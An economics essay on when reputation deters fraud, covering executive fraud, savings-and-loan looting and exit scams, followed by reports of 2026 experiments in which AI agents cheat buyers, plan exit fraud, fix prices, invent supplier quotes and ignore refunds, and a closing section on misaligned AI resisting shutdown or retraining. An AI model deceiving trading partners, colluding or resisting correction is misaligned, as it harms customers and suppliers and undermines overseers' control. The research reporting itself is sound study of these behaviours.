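A manager bears part of a company's reputational penalty only by losing share value, pay or a job. Suppose a manager owns 1 percent of a company and can earn a $2 million bonus through a fraud that will cost the company $100 million when it comes out. The manager loses $1 million on the shares, so unless the company fires the manager or takes back the bonus, the manager comes out $1 million ahead even if exposure is certain.

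Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018), in *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, tried to add up the gains and losses for executives involved in serious cases of suspected false reporting between 2003 and 2015. The gains were bonuses, profits from selling shares and the rise in value of shares the executives kept. The losses were fines, the later fall in the share price and lost earnings.

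The average executive gained $10 million and lost $26.7 million, but some came out ahead despite being caught. Amiram and colleagues put this group at 25.9 percent in an earlier draft and 32.9 percent in the published version. In the draft, the executives who came out ahead had held fewer shares, and companies had fired only 7 percent of them.

The outcome depended heavily on whether the SEC had acted. Only 2.7 percent of executives ended up better off in SEC cases, compared with 32.1 percent when a company had corrected its accounts and its share price had fallen sharply. This may help explain why companies fired only 39 percent of the executives in this study, while 93 percent of the people in Karpoff and colleagues' cases lost their jobs. Of those fired, 64 percent found new work, usually at small private companies.

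These figures probably make fraud look too attractive. Amiram and colleagues left out executives in the SEC cases whom prosecutors were also investigating, because they could not estimate the monetary cost of prison, and they did not count disgrace. The sample also contains only people suspected of taking part in misconduct, who may have had more to gain from it than other managers.

Owning shares can make a manager feel the company's losses, but it can also make fraud more tempting. The finance chief of OCZ Technology, whom the SEC charged with accounting fraud, paid $130,000 in fines and repayments and lost about $7.1 million when the company's share price collapsed. But while the company was overstating its revenue, his shares had gained about $3.8 million in value, and he had made another $0.7 million from trading. Requiring managers to keep their shares for several years would reduce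 this temptation if the fraud came out before they could sell, but some frauds stay hidden for longer, as at Olympus, which concealed its losses for 20 years.

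## Field evidence on what happens when reputation stops mattering

In the models and the laboratory games, cheating increases as the last round approaches. Real companies seldom know which deal will be their last, but managers usually know before anyone else that their company is in danger of failing.

### Managers who expect to lose their jobs

The law professors Jennifer Arlen and William Carney applied this reasoning to lies told to investors in *Vicarious Liability for Fraud on Securities Markets* (1992). They argued that managers usually commit such fraud when they fear they are in their last period of employment. A manager at a healthy company risks a salary and a career by lying. If the company is about to fail, the manager may lose both anyway, and hiding the losses could give the business time to recover. Arlen and Carney thought the reported cases fitted this account. They favoured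 punishing the managers rather than the company, because a penalty on the company comes only after the fraud is discovered, when the manager may already be gone.

Spindler (2011) offers a rival account in which managers lie on behalf of current shareholders. Only current shareholders can vote, so even a loyal manager has a reason to keep the share price too high while some of them sell. Suppose a lie adds $10 million to a company's market value and is always discovered, but only after the shareholders have sold a fifth of their shares. They gain $2 million at the buyers' expense. Because they still own four-fifths of the company, a $2.5 million penalty on it would cancel the gain. If they had sold everything, no penalty on the company would affect them. Spindler therefore finds that some level of penalty on the company deters fraud perfectly, as long as not all the shareholders sell during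 the fraud.

Each account may be right about different companies. The evidence for the first is hard to interpret because fraud and financial trouble can be connected in several ways. Managers may be tempted to lie when their company is in trouble, exposure of fraud can ruin a company that was sound before, and financial trouble also brings hidden frauds to light.

Karpoff's essay in *Corporate Reputation Roundtable* by Balleisen, Clarke and colleagues (2013) describes how Xerox, in early 1997, began to record all the payments it expected from a copier lease as soon as the customer signed. This raised profits immediately but left less revenue to record later, so the company could hide the shortfall only by growing fast. It didn't grow fast enough, and in October 1999 it had to announce that profits would fall short of its projections. Investors guessed worse was to come. Had Xerox grown faster,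 they might not have found out about the accounting for years. Struggling companies will therefore be overrepresented among exposed frauds even if healthy companies commit fraud just as often.

### Airlines short of money

Lost luggage is easier to study than fraud because passengers notice it whether or not anyone investigates. Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, examined how mishandled baggage, punctuality and fares changed when US airlines fell into financial distress. They treated good service as an investment that costs money now and brings in revenue later. Service got worse during distress, as one would expect if the airlines cared less about future customers.

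Bad service could have caused the financial distress by driving passengers away. Phillips and Sertsios tried to control for this, which makes their result more convincing than a simple comparison of rich and poor airlines. A harder problem is that an airline short of cash may be unable to pay enough baggage handlers, however much it values its reputation.

The results for bankruptcy offer a little more evidence, because service was better in bankruptcy than in distress. Bankruptcy can improve an airline's chances of survival rather than reduce them, since American law lets it keep flying while it renegotiates its debts. But bankruptcy also lets the airline pause payments to creditors, and service may have improved for that reason alone.

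### Owners who gain from failure

In both of these cases the people in charge would presumably have preferred the company to survive. *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) describes owners who did better if their company failed. Its main example is the American savings and loan industry of the 1980s. Savings and loans, or thrifts, took deposits and lent most of the money to home buyers. The government insured the deposits, so depositors had little reason to ask whether a thrift was honest. Private lenders would not keep lending to an owner who could rob them without some protection, such as collateral or the owner's reputation, but the government went on guaranteeing the debts anyway.

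Akerlof and Romer's model compares what a thrift is really worth with the most its owner can take out before it fails. The owner does best by running the thrift well unless the second amount is larger, in which case the owner takes the money and leaves the government with the debts. For example, an owner who can take $8 million out of a thrift worth $5 million gains $3 million by letting it fail.

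The total loss can be far larger than the amount the owner takes out. An owner who expects the thrift to fail doesn't care what its investments will be worth afterwards. A building project that wastes $50 million is attractive to that owner if it produces paper profits that allow another $1 million to be withdrawn.

For illegal ways of taking money out, the model subtracts the expected cost of prosecution and lawsuits, including any damage to the owner's reputation. Looting is most attractive when the thrift is worth little and this cost is low. A troubled thrift is therefore at greater risk of looting, but the owner of a solvent one may also choose bankruptcy if the accounting rules are lax enough.

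Thrift regulation was very lax in the 1980s. By January 1982, regulators had cut the capital that thrifts needed from 5 percent of assets to 3 percent. New thrifts had 20 years to reach the full requirement and could start with as little as 0.15 percent, or $1.5 million for every $1 billion in assets. A single person could now own a thrift, which had previously needed at least 400 shareholders.

Property loans were a convenient source of paper profits. A thrift could lend a developer the whole cost of a project, plus the developer's fee and the first few years of interest. It could then record the interest as income, although it was only getting its own money back. The developer could not default until the money lent for interest ran out, even if the building was worthless.

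Honest developers had good reason to refuse such a deal, because defaulting on a big project would make it harder for them to borrow again, so the thrift's owners needed developers who didn't mind defaulting. Empire Savings and Loan, in Mesquite, Texas, offered finder's fees to anyone who could bring in a new "developer", and required only a financial statement clean enough to satisfy the bank examiners. Some of the buildings from deals like these in Texas were so bad that they could only be demolished.

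Thrifts could also make paper profits by taking over failed thrifts. In one of Akerlof and Romer's worked examples, a thrift pays nothing for another whose debts exceed the market value of its assets by $800 million. The accounting rules let the buyer recognise the gains on the acquired mortgages over seven years but spread the cost over forty, so it can pay out an extra $43 million a year for the first seven. Its reported profits fall after that, but by then the owners would presumably have left.

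Many thrifts kept poor records of their loans, did not check what applicants told them, and sometimes did not even require an application. Akerlof and Romer argue that such lenders can't have cared whether the loans were good. Their argument challenges economists' usual explanation of the thrift crisis, which was that owners of nearly bankrupt thrifts were gambling. These owners had a strong incentive to take big risks, because depositors were insured and the owners kept the winnings if the bets paid off. But an owner who was gambling would still want borrowers to repay. The argument is fairly persuasive for the worst thrifts, though it does not show how common looting was.

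In the thrift industry, distress preceded fraud more clearly than in most fraud cases. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of old fixed-rate mortgages, and by 1980 the industry owed over $100 billion more than its assets were worth. Many of the insolvent thrifts had been run honestly.

Distress did not make looting inevitable. Mutual savings banks held assets similar to the thrifts', but a different regulator limited what they could do while it waited for interest rates to fall. That regulator spent about $7 billion rescuing them between 1981 and 1986. At the same cost per dollar of assets, rescuing the thrifts would have cost about $28 billion.

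Ownership seems to have mattered too. In some thrifts, called mutuals, the depositors were the legal owners, and nobody could easily pocket the proceeds of looting. Between 1983 and 1988, 8.1 percent of mutual thrifts failed, compared with 26.8 percent of those with shareholders. Akerlof and Romer estimate that if every thrift had cost the government as much per dollar of assets as the mutuals did, the bill would have been just under $60 billion in 1993 money, rather than the actual $140 billion.

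Looting cannot explain the whole $80 billion difference. Thrifts with shareholders also had more reason to gamble, and people who wanted to take risks may have preferred to own them. These thrifts' assets grew more than fourfold between 1982 and 1987, while the mutuals' assets hardly changed. Still, the comparison is good evidence that the crisis was much worse where owners could take money out.

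Looting also hurt people who had no dealings with the thrifts. Akerlof and Romer suggest that looters' demand for building land in Dallas pushed up prices, which honest developers took as a sign that the city needed more offices. In their model, if only one developer in ten judged demand independently and the rest followed prices, the looters' effect on land prices would be ten times as large as if everyone were well informed. In 1985, when nearly a quarter of office space stood empty in both Dallas/Fort Worth and Houston, developers built about 20 million square feet of offices in Dallas/Fort Worth and 3.5 million in Houston. But Houston depended more on oil, so looting doesn't explain the whole difference.

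Akerlof and Romer find a similar pattern in Chile, where the government fixed the exchange rate in 1979. Banks could borrow dollars at about 15 percent and lend them to companies in the same business group, which lent in pesos at about 50 percent. They could all take the difference as profit until the peso fell, then leave the government with the debts. The local affiliates of foreign banks did not do this, and they survived the devaluation. They may have behaved better because their parent banks had reputations to protect elsewhere, but the Banco del Estado de Chile also behaved better, and it was simply run conservatively.

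### Sellers about to leave

An online seller can plan an exit without being in financial trouble. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), Cabral and Hortaçsu examined eBay sellers' histories and found that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their average over their time on the site. The last-period problem predicts this, since a seller about to stop selling may no longer bother to pack carefully or to ship at all.

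The complaints might also have caused the exits. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing 5 percent to shrinking 8 percent, and further complaints arrived faster than the first. Sellers with worse records were also more likely to leave. Illness is another possible explanation, since a sick seller might ship late and then quit without meaning to cheat anyone. The eBay records are consistent with sellers running down their reputations on purpose, but they can't show how many did.

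The motive is easier to see when the operators of an entire market disappear. On anonymous sites that sell illegal drugs, the operator often holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. This protects buyers from dishonest sellers, but it gives the operator a large amount of other people's money. If a site charges a 5 percent commission and holds each payment for two weeks, its operators have two weeks' sales in hand, equal to 40 weeks of commission. If they expect the police to close the site before then, they will make more by leaving with the money.

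In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then the leading online drug market, left with their customers' money. Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin studied the episode in *The economic functioning of online drugs markets* (2019), using data on more than 1.5 million sales. Reputation had worked rather well among the sellers. Buyers gave few bad ratings, and sellers who got them lost sales and often left the market. But reputation did not restrain the operators, who had no plans to trade under that name again. Customers were also unlikely to get a court's help in pursuing them.

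After Evolution closed, buyers and sellers moved to other sites, and online drug trading kept growing. The customers' losses therefore did little to discourage the next operator from doing the same, since an anonymous operator could open a new site without customers knowing about the old one.

### A customer that needs its suppliers

Reputation can also fail to deter misconduct when the cheated customer has to keep buying from the same supplier. Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (*Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence*, 1999) studied how share prices reacted to press reports that military suppliers were under investigation, indicted or suspended for fraud. Prices fell significantly on average, but much less for companies among the 100 largest defence contractors, even after allowing for company size, type of fraud and previous offences.

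Contractors outside the top 100 lost market value and then lost government business. Their losses in market value were related to the share of their revenue that came from government contracts, which suggests that investors were worried about those contracts in particular. Changes in share value and government revenue were negligible for the influential contractors in the top 100.

One explanation is that the government can't easily replace a company that builds its submarines or fighter aircraft. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting*, call the government the single largest buyer of goods, but its buying power doesn't help when it has no alternative supplier. It can more easily drop a supplier of boots or office furniture.

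The title of Karpoff and colleagues' paper suggests another explanation, that large contractors have enough influence to avoid punishment. The two explanations are hard to separate because the companies the government depends on most are also likely to have the most influence. In either case, the government is both the customer and the body that decides whether to ban the supplier, so a lost contract can be both a reputational penalty and an official punishment.

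The government has continued to do business with many companies that defrauded it. A 2011 Pentagon report listed dozens of contractors convicted of criminal fraud and hundreds more that had faced civil judgments, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). A later report, covering 2013 to 2017, named only nine firms that the government had suspended or debarred, meaning banned from new contracts. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained in *Fraud Convictions and Settlements Won't Staunch Flow of Pentagon Contract Dollars* that the Pentagon had not suspended or debarred the vast majority of the contractors concerned.

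The military supplier L-3 had 15 entries in POGO's database of misconduct, dating back to 2007. Six were for contract fraud, and the company had paid more than $45 million in fines, penalties and settlements. The government briefly suspended one of its units in 2010 for allegedly spying on a military computer network. L-3's record shows that a supplier can accumulate many entries and still keep its customer. It doesn't prove that L-3 is less honest than a smaller company, because a large company has more contracts and therefore more chances to break the rules.

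### Has reputation weakened in finance?

Jonathan Macey, a law professor at Yale, thinks that reputation no longer restrains financial companies as it once did. In his essay in the collection by Balleisen and colleagues, he describes the history of Bankers Trust, which a group of New York banks founded in 1903 to manage clients' investments. Its early clients were mostly other banks, and its business depended on their trust.

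Bankers Trust later became a pioneer in trading complicated financial contracts. The system it developed for measuring the risk of its trades became the industry standard, but it left out the risk to the bank's reputation. The bank also began paying many executives mainly through bonuses, which could be huge. Macey writes that the bank came to see its clients as the other side of a trade rather than as customers.

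In 1994 two of those clients, Procter & Gamble and Gibson Greeting Cards, sued the bank, saying it had sold them high-risk contracts without properly disclosing the dangers. The case produced 6,500 taped conversations, in which staff showed they didn't care about their clients' interests. One employee described the business as luring people into a calm and then ripping them off. Corporate clients no longer wanted to deal with the bank, and it lost its top officers and eventually its independence.

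Macey contrasts this with the financial companies that took its place. He says they did things at least as serious and paid hundreds of millions of dollars to settle government lawsuits, yet still flourish.

In *The Death of Corporate Reputation* (2013), Macey makes a similar argument about auditors and credit rating agencies. Auditors used to depend on their firm's reputation, so partners had reason to stop one another from cutting corners. Macey thinks professionals now rely more on their own reputations, which they can take to another employer. An audit partner at Arthur Andersen whose career depended on keeping Enron happy could therefore gain from conduct that was disastrous for the firm. Rating agencies were protected by regulations that required many investors to use ratings from approved agencies, so companies issuing bonds had to buy those ratings whether or not anyone trusted them.

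Karpoff draws nearly the opposite lesson. After the Enron scandal, he told the University of Washington that market discipline does more than regulation to keep people honest in the millions of transactions that no official oversees. He expected the scandal to make fear of a reputational penalty an even stronger deterrent. In the 2013 collection, he attributes most of Xerox's loss in market value to reputational damage. He accepts that reputation does little to prevent pollution, but thinks it gives most companies a huge incentive to treat their trading partners well.

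Andersen's collapse can support either side of the argument over whether reputation restrains misconduct. Clients left in large numbers, as Karpoff would expect, but the fear of losing them had not prevented the bad audits. It is also unclear how much of the collapse was due to lost trust. Prosecutors indicted the firm in 2002, and because a conviction would have barred it from auditing listed companies, clients had a reason to leave even if they still trusted their own auditor.

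Macey's contrast between Bankers Trust and its successors is suggestive, but survival is a poor measure of whether reputation matters. Xerox survived too, after losing billions. Most of the companies in the British study of regulatory fines were financial, and those that had wronged customers or investors lost far more in market value than they paid. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that reputation no longer matters in finance. Reputation may still matter less than it once did, since the study covers only 2001 to 2011 and cannot show whether the losses would have been larger in the 1970s.

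Macey's evidence may also have a simpler explanation. Bankers Trust's clients could move to banks that seemed more honest. But if every large bank has paid to settle similar lawsuits, a client gains little by leaving one for another. Clients might then care about honesty as much as they ever did but be unable to punish a dishonest bank by taking their business elsewhere.

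## Experiments with AI agents in repeated markets

In 2026 researchers gave AI agents many of the tests that economists had designed for people. The agents ran on large language models, programs such as GPT and Claude that are trained on huge amounts of human writing. By writing text, a model can set prices, answer email and place orders, so it can run a small business in a simulation. Developers release new models every few months, and a result for one model may not hold for the next.

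### An expert market run by GPT-5.1

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (March 2026), Erlei and Meub had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play every part in the credence-goods market that Dulleck and colleagues had tested on people. Each market had four sellers and four buyers. In every round, each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be small or big. A cheap treatment cost the seller $2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and fixed either kind. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and buyers chose a seller or stayed out. Buyers who stayed out got $1.60. The others paid the seller's price and got $10 if the treatment worked.

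Only the seller knew how big a buyer's problem was. A dishonest seller could give the cheap treatment to a buyer with a big problem, or charge the higher price for the cheap treatment. Buyers could not detect overcharging, but they could tell from their earnings when a treatment had failed.

When the market lasted a single round, buyers stayed out unless the sellers had instructions to maximise both sides' total earnings. When it lasted 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices, and in the markets with profit-seeking sellers, almost all buyers took part from the fourth round on.

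Repetition therefore brought buyers into the market, but it barely reduced cheating. In some markets each seller kept the same label throughout, so buyers could recognise one who had cheated them, while in others the labels changed every round. The table shows the percentage of trades in which sellers cheated, with the human results that Erlei and Meub used for comparison.

| Sellers | Too little treatment, anonymous | Too little treatment, recognisable | Overcharging, anonymous | Overcharging, recognisable |
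|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8 | 86.7 | 61.5 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1, own profit | 100 | 100 | 99.4 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 1.7 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.1, total earnings | 6.4 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| People | 73 | 64 | 79 | 62 |

Recognisable sellers with no stated goal gave too little treatment somewhat less often, but they overcharged in every trade. Erlei and Meub also recorded sellers' planned actions toward every buyer, including those who went elsewhere. By that measure, being recognisable reduced undertreatment by about 6 percentage points and overcharging by about 2. The effect of reputation on these sellers was small, and the direction of its effect on overcharging depends on the measure.

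The buyers watched prices but did not punish cheating, so sellers had little reason to be honest. Buyers facing recognisable, profit-seeking sellers paid about $4.10 on average. These sellers always used the cheap treatment, which worked only half the time, so a buyer could expect to gain $5 and keep about 90 cents of it after paying, compared with $1.60 for staying out. Over the 16 rounds, the four buyers earned $55 in total, less than the $102 they would have earned by never trading.

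The sellers' instructions mattered far more than their reputations. Telling GPT-5.1 to care only about fairness between itself and the buyer nearly ended undertreatment, although these sellers often gave buyers more treatment than they needed. Telling it to maximise total earnings also made cheating rare, but those sellers charged so little that the four together lost about $60 over the 16 rounds, which a real business could not sustain.

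Theory predicts a weak effect of reputation in this experiment because the instructions stated the number of rounds. As Erlei and Meub point out, backward induction then gives a profit-seeking seller no reason to protect its reputation, even in the first round. The experiment cannot show whether GPT-5.1 would be more honest in a market with no known end. The buyers' behaviour is more worrying, because a seller whose customers return after being cheated has little to fear however long the market lasts.

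### Ratings and deposits

Each GPT-5.1 buyer had information only about its own dealings with sellers. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues tested public ratings in May 2026, using the 2024 model GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers. The platform fixed the prices. A seller made $4 by selling a good product and $6 by selling a bad one as good.

The researchers asked the sellers about their plans before they acted. Every seller planned to cheat shortly before leaving the market, and 63 percent planned to come back under a new identity. They behaved better than they had planned, with an average of 46 fraudulent sales out of 357 in a run, or about one in eight. Ratings may explain the honest sales, but so may the model's training, and the experiment had no market without ratings for comparison.

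In another version, sellers could back a claim with a deposit of $8. A buyer who suspected a lie could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and a seller who had lied then lost the deposit, turning a gain of $6 into a loss of $2. Unlike a rating, a deposit deters lying even in the last round. Fraudulent sales fell to 14 out of 462, and sellers' total profits rose by almost a third because buyers bought more.

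Lei and colleagues ran each version of the experiment only five times. The deposits did not always reduce fraud. When messages to the sellers described a price war, fraud was about as common with deposits as without them.

### A simulated year in the vending business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, gives them a longer and less tidy task. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

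Some of the models fixed prices. In February 2026 Futurism reported that, in a business simulation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It had also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later in simulated time. In June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

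The models sometimes broke their price agreements. In a contest reported that summer, they were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). Across all the runs, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The broken agreements benefited the simulated customers, who were not party to them.

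Refunds are a better test of whether a model will be honest without a threat. TechRepublic reports that across six Arena runs, Claude Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty, which sets the expected loss from cheating in the honesty condition to zero. GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same customers, so either its training made it more willing to pay or it expected a penalty that Opus 5 did not.

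AI agents running vending businesses deceived their suppliers, who should have been the safest from cheating because the businesses needed them all year. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had a lower offer from another distributor, and Opus 5 also made up competing quotes. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports tests from September in which none of the three models fixed prices but all of them deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments and had written this down as a policy.

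GPT-6 Sol cheated its suppliers and still won three of the four Arena games, so the cheating evidently did not ruin it. This may reflect the simulation more than the model. If the simulated suppliers rarely found out about the cheating, or kept trading when they did, the models had no reputation to protect.

Training seems to change how a model behaves under the same incentives. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, released between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, joined fewer cartels than its predecessors. The company found none of the deception it had seen in those models. Opus 4.8 also earned less, but a handful of runs per model is too few to tell whether honesty was the cause.

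### Counting the lies

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines all 2,583 emails that 13 models sent one another in 20 Arena runs, whereas Andon Labs' reports consist largely of striking examples. The models' instructions were to run their businesses profitably and did not mention honesty. An AI classifier read each email, and a program checked its factual claims against the simulation's records. In August the researchers reported that 12.6 percent of the emails contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices.

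About two-thirds of these emails made false factual claims, often about payments or deliveries that the sender said it had made. Many may have been mistakes. A second AI classifier checked summaries of the model's reasoning, which were available for 218 of the flagged emails. It confirmed bad intentions in only 33, mostly in proposals to fix prices, and found no clear intention to mislead in any of the 131 that made false claims. The summaries don't contain the full reasoning, so the true numbers may be higher. But all 137 false claims about payments concerned facts that the sender could have checked in its own bank records. In ordinary emails, agents also kept only 32 percent of their promises to send money or goods.

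An agent's next email to a competitor was more likely to be misleading or collusive if that competitor had recently sent it such an email. The odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 10 percent chance to about 15 percent. But answering a lie with another lie hurts the first liar much less than losing a customer would.

The last-period problem predicts more cheating towards the end of the year. Li and colleagues found the opposite, with the odds of cheating falling by about 10 percent every 30 days, or roughly three-quarters over the year. Bankruptcies among the worst agents may explain some of this decline, but not all of it, because individual agents also cheated less over time. Agents may have tested their competitors early on and then settled into a routine.

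All of these figures depend on the classifier. One of the researchers labelled 50 emails by hand as a check, and the classifier caught only 57 percent of those the researcher flagged. Classifiers based on two other companies' models gave similar overall rates (11.5 and 10.4 percent).

### Foresight, training or imitation

An AI agent that behaves well might do so for at least three reasons. It might predict that it would lose future trade if it cheated. Its developers might have trained it to be honest whatever the payoff. Or it might be imitating people, since its training text contains many examples of human conduct, including descriptions of these same games.

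The explanations predict different behavior. An agent that acts on foresight should cheat when it has no future dealings to lose or when nobody will hear about it. An agent trained to be honest should behave the same whether or not these conditions hold. An agent that imitates people should cheat when they do, which in games of known length usually means cooperating for most of the game and cheating near the end.

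Erlei and Meub's results count against the idea that GPT-5.1 simply imitates people, because its sellers cheated almost always or almost never, depending on their instructions, while human sellers fell in between. The behaviour of the sellers given no goal also counts against the idea that training had made GPT-5.1 honest in this kind of market. Most other experiments reveal less about whether training makes agents honest, because the researchers tell the agent to maximise its own payoff, and an agent that cheats may simply be following that instruction.

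*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) found little sign that AI agents have a fixed level of honesty. Agents based on GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played six games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, announced what they would do, and then acted.

Claude never acted against its announcements in a game where everyone's reward depended on the least effort that anyone made. Llama did so 98.6 percent of the time in a game about going to a bar that is enjoyable only when fewer than half the group turn up. In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90 percent of the breaches already appeared in the models' private plans. The models generated those plans as text, so the plans may not reveal what produced the choices.

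Repetition sometimes made the agents more truthful. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, all the Claude agents broke their word in the first round, but only 6 percent did in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent did in later rounds. GPT-5.2 broke its word at least 90 percent of the time throughout. In a game where everyone would lose unless somebody volunteered to bear a cost, the rate at which GPT-5.2 broke its word rose from 10 percent to more than 33 percent. Some broken announcements did no harm. The Llama agents announced that they would order expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, which left the whole group better off.

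The best test of foresight comes from Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. Their agents played a game in which one agent could pay a cost to give another a larger benefit. No pair ever met twice, so a donor could be repaid only by others who had heard of its generosity. In some games the recipient could send everyone a message about how the donor had behaved. In theory, this gossip can sustain cooperation if the game has no known end and

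d ≥ cost to the donor / benefit to the recipient,

where d is the discount factor. If giving costs 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, d has to be at least one third.

The researchers tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and four chat models, which answer more directly. Without gossip, the reasoning models never gave. With gossip and no known last round, they gave between 69 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. They mostly stopped giving when the game had a known last round, even with gossip, and they gave less when the discount factor was lower.

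This is the result we would expect from foresight, and neither trained-in generosity nor imitation of human players explains it well. But the models' training data also includes writing about game theory, so they may be reproducing the textbook answer to a standard game. That would look the same as foresight here and might not carry over to an unfamiliar business. Each agent also had only four chances to give in a game, and the researchers ran each version five times.

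Some of the chat models were generous even when a selfish player would have had no reason to be. GPT-4o mini gave 36 percent of the time without gossip, when nobody could reward it for giving. Foresight cannot explain this generosity. It could have come from training or imitation, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

In *CoopEval* (April 2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of sustaining cooperation. They told six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise their own points in four games. In the scores below, 0 means universal cheating and 1 means full cooperation.

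| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One round, no other help | 0.07 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Changing partners, with their recent record | 0.32 |
| Changing partners, with their record and their past partners' records | 0.23 |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 |

Repetition helped a great deal when partners stayed the same. A record of how a new partner had treated others helped much less, and adding more history made the results slightly worse. This is a bad sign for markets in which AI agents mostly meet strangers and rely on records. The averages include some models that played poorly. When the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models scored best, cooperation in games with the same partner rose to 0.99. The researchers ran each match-up only three times, so the averages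 are more reliable than the result for any single pairing.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. When the models kept the same partner, this did not change how much they cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people respond strongly to such changes once they have some practice, so the models might seem to lack foresight.

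The payoffs weaken that conclusion. A player who cheated a cooperator gained 1 point and then lost 1 point in every later round, so the honesty condition held whenever the chance of another round was at least one half. The researchers tested only chances well above that, so a model with perfect foresight could have cooperated equally in every case. Comparing chances of 0.3 and 0.7 would have been more informative. The games with changing partners are harder to reconcile with foresight, because the models cooperated more in those games when another round was less likely.

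Another way to test for foresight is to make lying costly for some sellers and free for others. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, did this in July with four models: Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The models wrote competing product listings, and they invented many of the features they added even when their instructions told them to be honest. The platform could not check the listings. It saw only customer complaints, some of them mistaken, and lowered a seller's rating by

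c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here D is the share of customers who complain, τ is the share that the platform forgives, and r is the seller's current rating on a scale from 0 to 1. Together, c and λ set how harsh the penalty is. Yang and colleagues set τ at about 7.5 percent, so that honest sellers would not suffer for mistaken complaints, and λ at about 3.6. A seller with a perfect rating therefore loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with a rating of zero. This counteracts the protection from suspicion that a good record tends to give a seller. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 percent under a flat penalty.

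The penalty protected customers by moving sales away from dishonest sellers, but by itself it barely changed how much the models lied. They lied less only when the researchers added a reminder, after each fall in a seller's rating, to reconsider whatever might have hurt its reputation and sales. Sellers that could not remember earlier reminders went back to lying when their ratings recovered. When sellers could remember them, the rate of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

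Because an unrelated note sent at the same moments as the reminder had no effect, Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because sellers who saw the reminder every round became honest even if lying carried no penalty. The reminder's wording may therefore explain much of its effect. A seller with foresight also should not have needed a reminder. Yet when the instructions explained in every round that lying would lower a seller's rating and then its sales, about half of the features that sellers added were still invented. A fairer test would send the same occasional reminder to sellers who can lie without penalty.

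## Whether reputation would restrain long-lived AI systems

The AI agents in these experiments had little to lose, because their dealings with suppliers and customers ended when the simulation did. Several writers have asked what would happen if an AI system traded for years and kept what it earned. They mostly assume that the system can plan how to reach its goals and that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Any restraint then has to come from what the system would lose by misbehaving.

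### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, start from present law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. A developer that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system can prevent this only by resisting. They model the conflict as a game that humans and AIs play once. If the two sides leave each other alone, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking, so both attack.

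Some argue that threatening punishment would achieve little against an AI system that already expects its developer to shut it down. Such a system is in the same position as a firm with no future sales to lose.

One proposed solution is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A promise by humans and AI systems not to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, and the two sides can keep making them. In a numerical example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

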